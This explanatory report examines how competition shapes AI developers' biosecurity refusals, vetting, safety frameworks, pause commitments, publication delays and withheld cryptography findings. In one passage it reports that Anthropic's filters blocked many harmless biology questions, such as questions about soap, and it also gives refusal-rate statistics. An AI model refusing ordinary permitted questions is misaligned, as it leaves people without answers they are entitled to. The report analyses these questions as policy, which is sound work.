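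An early version of the model, tested without filters, refused only 2% of requests in one high-risk category, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request. Every version had refused these requests with the normal safeguards on, so ordinary users would probably not have noticed the fault. It would have mattered more for vetted customers, because a company may switch off filters for people it trusts, which leaves the model's own refusals as the last automatic barrier.

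SecureBio's other results show why that barrier matters. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the new model with its outer filters off got about 61% of the questions it answered right, compared with about 22% for human experts.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check its vetting in the same way. OpenAI's card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 describes the process but doesn't give the number of applicants rejected or accounts closed, so readers can't tell how strict the vetting is. OpenAI could publish these totals without revealing much to an attacker. An outside auditor could also submit test applications from invented companies with plausible stories and report how many OpenAI approved.

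### A trial with 153 beginners

Scores on written tests don't show how much a model helps a person at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured this. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

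The participants attempted five laboratory tasks related to virology, such as growing cells. The main measure was how many finished a core set of the tasks. Hong and colleagues registered their plan beforehand, so they could not pick a more favorable measure afterwards. They also kept the investigators from knowing who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean AI was a hindrance.

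The trial could have missed a large effect because so few people finished, as Marshall and colleagues also point out. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have shown a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The result is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn most beginners into competent virologists within weeks, but much weaker evidence against a moderate benefit.

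The trial is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models when the trial was being prepared, scored about 44% on the virology test where GPT-6.2 Astra now scores about 61%. Newer models also work as agents that can plan a project, search the literature and analyse the results. But o3 was already beating experts on that written test, and people with models of its generation still mostly failed in the laboratory. Higher scores may not help beginners much if they fail because of poor manual technique or contaminated samples.

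Unlike beginners, experts already know how to grow cells, so an AI could save them time on the parts that remain difficult, such as choosing a design or working out why an experiment failed. Vetted access gives these experts the least restricted models. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore can't use the beginners' trial to estimate how much harm a dishonest customer could do. A trial with trained biologists and harmless stand-in tasks would be more useful, although it would be expensive and the models might be out of date before anyone published the results.

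### Is rivalry weakening the safeguards?

There is some evidence that companies relax their refusals to win customers. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind to answer questions that its general models refuse, and it publicised Claude's refusals when it launched a competing product. Weeks after biologists complained, Anthropic loosened its filters on Opus 5.5. SecureBio found that xAI's Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of high-risk questions in early October and only about 80% a month later. Grok already answered nearly all the harmless questions before the change, so honest researchers gained very little from it.

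But the record better fits a second explanation, that the pressure has mostly made safeguards more precise. If Anthropic had simply given in to its customers, Opus 5.5 should have answered more of the dangerous questions too, and it hardly did. Gemini 3.1 Pro became stricter. OpenAI fixed the fault SecureBio had found before releasing the model, and it limited GPT-6 Rosalind to a smaller group of customers than it had suggested in September.

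Anthropic's behaviour is also evidence against a prediction from the theory that describes competition as a race, which is that developers will first drop the safeguards that protect people other than their customers. In September, Anthropic put filters on Opus 5.5 that blocked many harmless questions, while OpenAI was trying to win the same biologists as customers. Anthropic must have expected some of them to leave. A company that cared only about sales would have waited until its filters were more accurate.

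Competition may not have caused the improvement, though. Filters can improve as the technology does, and the European Union's rules for general AI models, in force since August 2025, have put more pressure on developers to assess such risks formally. Even without competitors, Anthropic would have had good reason to stop refusing questions about soap.

A company under pressure could become less careful about vetting customers, which would please drug companies, while keeping its public model strict. This is the more worrying possibility because outsiders can't see what happens with vetted customers, whereas SecureBio would notice if the public model changed.

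### Controlling the data instead

Refusals by one company also achieve little if another company's model answers. Marshall and colleagues therefore want developers to agree on a common minimum. They would also keep the most dangerous topics out of training data, so that a model can reveal less if its filters fail.

Other scientists want to restrict access to the data itself. In February 2026, biosecurity specialists writing in *Science*, with the support of more than 100 researchers, proposed keeping most biological data open but requiring approval for access to the small part most useful for making dangerous viruses. Some developers already leave such data out of training voluntarily. The Arc Institute, for example, trained its DNA model Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants.

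Restricting biological training data could also limit open-weight models, which have no company checking each question. It works best for data that nobody has published yet, because copies of existing databases are already on computers around the world. It would also hinder some research, since a model trained without data on human viruses will be less help in designing a vaccine against one. But if the restrictions applied to every developer, no company could ignore them to win biologists from its rivals.

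## Policies and disclosure decisions: what rivalry changes

Each company writes its own safety framework, so each has had to decide what to do if a rival is less careful. Outsiders usually have to infer the effects of competition from timing, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all named competition in writing as a reason to change their precautions.

### If a rival drops its safeguards

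In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company would first have to meet these conditions:

1. Confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has actually changed.
2. Acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment.
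3. Conclude that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. Keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The clause reflects attackers' ability to switch to a less careful company's model. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it. The obvious worry is that one careless company could give all the others an excuse to be less careful.

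How much the clause allows depends mostly on the third condition. Suppose an attacker tries three companies' models, and each independently has a 95% chance of blocking him. The chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If one rival's blocking rate falls to 60%, the attacker's chance rises to 46%. OpenAI could then cut its own rate to 65% and still be more careful than that rival, but this would raise the attacker's chance to 63%. That is clearly a meaningful increase, so OpenAI should keep its safeguards as they are. If the rival's model blocked nothing, the attacker would succeed anyway, and OpenAI could relax its safeguards without adding to the total risk.

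These figures are invented, but they suggest that an honest reading of the clause allows large cuts only when a rival offers almost no protection. This is most likely with a powerful open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards. However, OpenAI would make the judgement itself and would benefit from a lenient one.

OpenAI has promised to announce any use of the clause, and no such announcement is widely known. When it trained GPT-Rosalind to refuse fewer biology questions, it justified the change by saying that it vets customers, and didn't cite a rival. In 2026 OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

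Google DeepMind argued in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that some precautions do society much less good unless every relevant developer takes them. Guarding a model against theft, for example, achieves little if thieves can steal an equally capable one from another developer. Google DeepMind therefore recommended these precautions to the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them may depend on what other developers do. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to announce a change or to stay more careful than the least careful rival, so outsiders might not notice if it adjusted its precautions in response to other developers.

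### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic used to make a stronger promise. It had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, in which Anthropic said it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

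The October 2024 version already included an exception to the promise in a footnote, where Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted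 by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

The argument has some force when the leading companies are close together. If Anthropic paused for a year while its rivals were three months behind, the pause would delay the most advanced AI by only three months, and Anthropic would end the year nine months behind them. Critics can answer that three months might be valuable in an emergency, and that a pause by a leading company could also push governments to act.

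They can also answer that a promise to pause is only needed when pausing would hurt the company. According to Semafor, a board member described the old approach as tying the company to the mast, as Ulysses had his sailors do to him because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. A company that drops its promise when competitors speed up does so in the situation where the promise was most likely to matter.

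By its own account, Anthropic made this change in anticipation of what rivals might do. In version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, the company writes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

In return, Anthropic took on new duties to publish Risk Reports, which it aims to have outsiders review, and roadmaps of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. In an appendix, Anthropic says it aims to follow the stricter industry-wide list when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

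One threshold in Anthropic's new rules concerns AI that speeds up AI research itself. Anthropic counts it as met if it observes that the rate of progress has doubled or expects that it will. In its example, computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, a year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

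Meeting the threshold obliges Anthropic to keep logs of all critical AI development, fund ambitious security research and publish a Risk Report with at least one outside reviewer, but it doesn't oblige the company to stop. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop if the required safeguards weren't ready, so it is unclear whether it has yet needed the freedom it gave itself in February.

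Anthropic would prefer that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators. This view suits a company that would rather not slow down, but it may also be true. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Since February, whether they hold one back has depended more on whether they are required to.

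### Papers that come out late

Competition can also delay the publication of ordinary research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues to let a paper come out. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now. Google researchers wrote that paper in 2017, and all three companies' language models build on it.

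The newspaper also reported that the company had stopped research that made Gemini look worse than OpenAI's GPT-4. If so, the policy hid unfavorable results as well as trade secrets, and the hidden results would be a more serious problem for anyone trying to verify the company's claims.

Google DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing research and was updating its policies in ways that preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company said that the changes saved researchers from spending time on papers it would later reject for strategic or competitive reasons, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. By this person's account, competition was one reason the company rejected papers.

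The number of papers a laboratory publishes is also poor evidence against an embargo. A laboratory that finishes 20 strategic papers a month and holds each for six months will publish none of them for the first half-year, then 20 a month. Its annual total will then look normal, although every strategic paper is six months old when it is published. By then the company may have replaced the model that the paper describes, so outsiders can't use the paper to check claims about the model people are using.

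Google DeepMind has kept publishing science. It released a technical report on AlphaEvolve in May 2025, though not the code, and a paper on AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA, the next month. The full account of AlphaProof, the system behind its silver-medal score at the 2024 Olympiad, appeared in *Nature* sixteen months after the announcement, though some of that delay was probably ordinary refereeing. This record is consistent with the Financial Times, whose sources described restrictions on publishing generative AI research, where Google competes most directly with OpenAI. Scientific papers bring the company prestige and reveal less to rivals, but it did hold back AlphaFold 3's code to protect a drug business.

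### A discovery that neither company will publish

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had both found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind encryption while testing unreleased models. Encryption protects messages and payments by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Only a small group may see the findings.

They do publish such work when it seems harmless. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks that did not affect any system in use. On 30 November the company published papers on a theoretical attack that independent cryptographers considered impractical, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The secret findings are separate from these.

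Private talks with the government had begun in the summer. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and "to a lesser extent Google" told officials about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The officials worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

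In mid-November, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, The Information reported in *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'*, Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and restricted any such work to people who needed to know about it.

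On 2 December the NSA called the companies' discoveries "a significant threat" and urged an immediate move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The same day, it said in a joint statement with two other government bodies that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Eight technology companies, including all three frontier developers, backed the call to switch.

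The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Faisal (2026) pointed out in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the account relied on unnamed sources. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, and wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA has since disputed the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Chen's instruction would be consistent with such a request, but OpenAI could have made the same decision on its own.

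On 5 December the two companies issued a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website. They said they had found the weaknesses separately and promptly reported them to the government, and that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines", and were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Both would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027. They announced no pause, and defended testing their models' code-breaking abilities before release as a way to give defenders time.

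### Should the research slow down?

The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. She supports caution about disclosing dangerous results but opposes slowing the research that produces them (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for decades to break it and failed. She also argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so adversaries may find the same weakness whether or not American companies look for it. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

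Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her view because a third could presumably do so too. The best argument on the other side is that a discovery can be stolen only after someone has made it. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work.

A simple example with invented numbers shows why the chance of theft matters to this disagreement. Suppose an adversary would find a weakness unaided in four years. Replacing the vulnerable systems takes six years if nobody knows about the weakness, and three if officials do. Without the research, the systems are exposed for two years. With it, defenders finish before the adversary finds the weakness, unless a thief takes the discovery on the first day, which would expose the systems for three years. On these numbers, the research reduces the expected exposure if the chance of theft is below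 two thirds.

That supports Goldwasser's argument for the first discovery. The case for continuing is weaker once the government has issued its warning and companies have begun to switch, because each further discovery gives thieves something new to steal and may not make anyone switch faster. A temporary pause on the most dangerous problems could then make sense even if a general slowdown would not. Research would still be valuable for testing the replacement methods, which everyone will soon depend on.

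### Rivals can agree, but nobody can check

OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for the same customers and investors when they signed the statement. They had worked together before. In the summer of 2025 they tested each other's public models for safety problems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). In August 2026 both joined more than 100 companies in an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

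Cooperation was probably easier here than it would be elsewhere. Unlike a team in the race model, neither company stood to gain much by going first, since both depend on the encryption they might have broken. The government was also involved from the start and could have caused problems for a company that published. The companies gave up less recognition than it seems, because the statement made it public that both had models capable of finding such weaknesses. It would be harder to agree to hold back a profitable drug or a popular product.

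Secrecy also removed the checks that make mathematics the easiest science to verify. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid. The NSA had briefed his agency, so his statement is better evidence than the companies' word alone. But the public has to trust the officials, who have not explained how they checked the claim. Outsiders cannot judge how much the AI contributed or whether the two companies worked separately.

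Outsiders could only guess in the meantime. A week before the joint statement, the mathematician John Cook discussed rumours that the companies were hiding results too dangerous to publish, and gave a reason to doubt them (Cook, 2026, *Cryptography in the Age of AI*). *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) described the speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply that week. The Rupture Brief reported that it rose by about 3% after the companies' statement and lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

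The companies could allow some checking without revealing anything dangerous. Each could now publish a *hash* of its findings, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the document. Once the world had changed its encryption, the company could release the papers, and anyone could check them against the hash to confirm what it had known at the time. The mathematicians behind First Proof did something similar when they posted encrypted answers before the contest. A hash doesn't show that the mathematics is right, so a panel of independent cryptographers would still have to read the papers in confidence.

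### Rivalry or something else?

The decisions differ in how directly the evidence connects them to competition:

| Decision | Evidence that rivalry mattered | Other plausible causes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause on careless rivals, 2025 | OpenAI names other developers' conduct as the trigger | A general wish for flexibility |
| Anthropic's end to unilateral pauses, 2026 | Anthropic gives it as the reason | Thresholds that are hard to define in advance; a coming share sale |
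| Google DeepMind's delayed papers | Researchers' accounts, partly conceded in the company's defence | Quality control; security |
| OpenAI's shorter safety tests, 2025 | Accounts from people familiar with the tests | Automated testing |
| Secrecy about the cryptography findings | None | Danger to the public; government pressure |
| Limits on GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities, 2026 | None | OpenAI's own safety threshold; fear of liability |

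Shorter testing periods are the most direct sign that rivalry reduces precautions in practice, though the case is disputed. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to examine an OpenAI model now had days, and its sources blamed competitive pressure. The Decoder noted that OpenAI revised its framework shortly after such reports. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient, which is plausible, but automated tests find only the problems they were designed to look for. In 2026 SecureBio had 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time to find a fault and have OpenAI fix it.

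The limits on Astra point the other way. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in September the model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first. OpenAI kept back something that paying customers would have wanted while it was preparing to sell shares, although announcing that a model is too powerful for general release is also good advertising.
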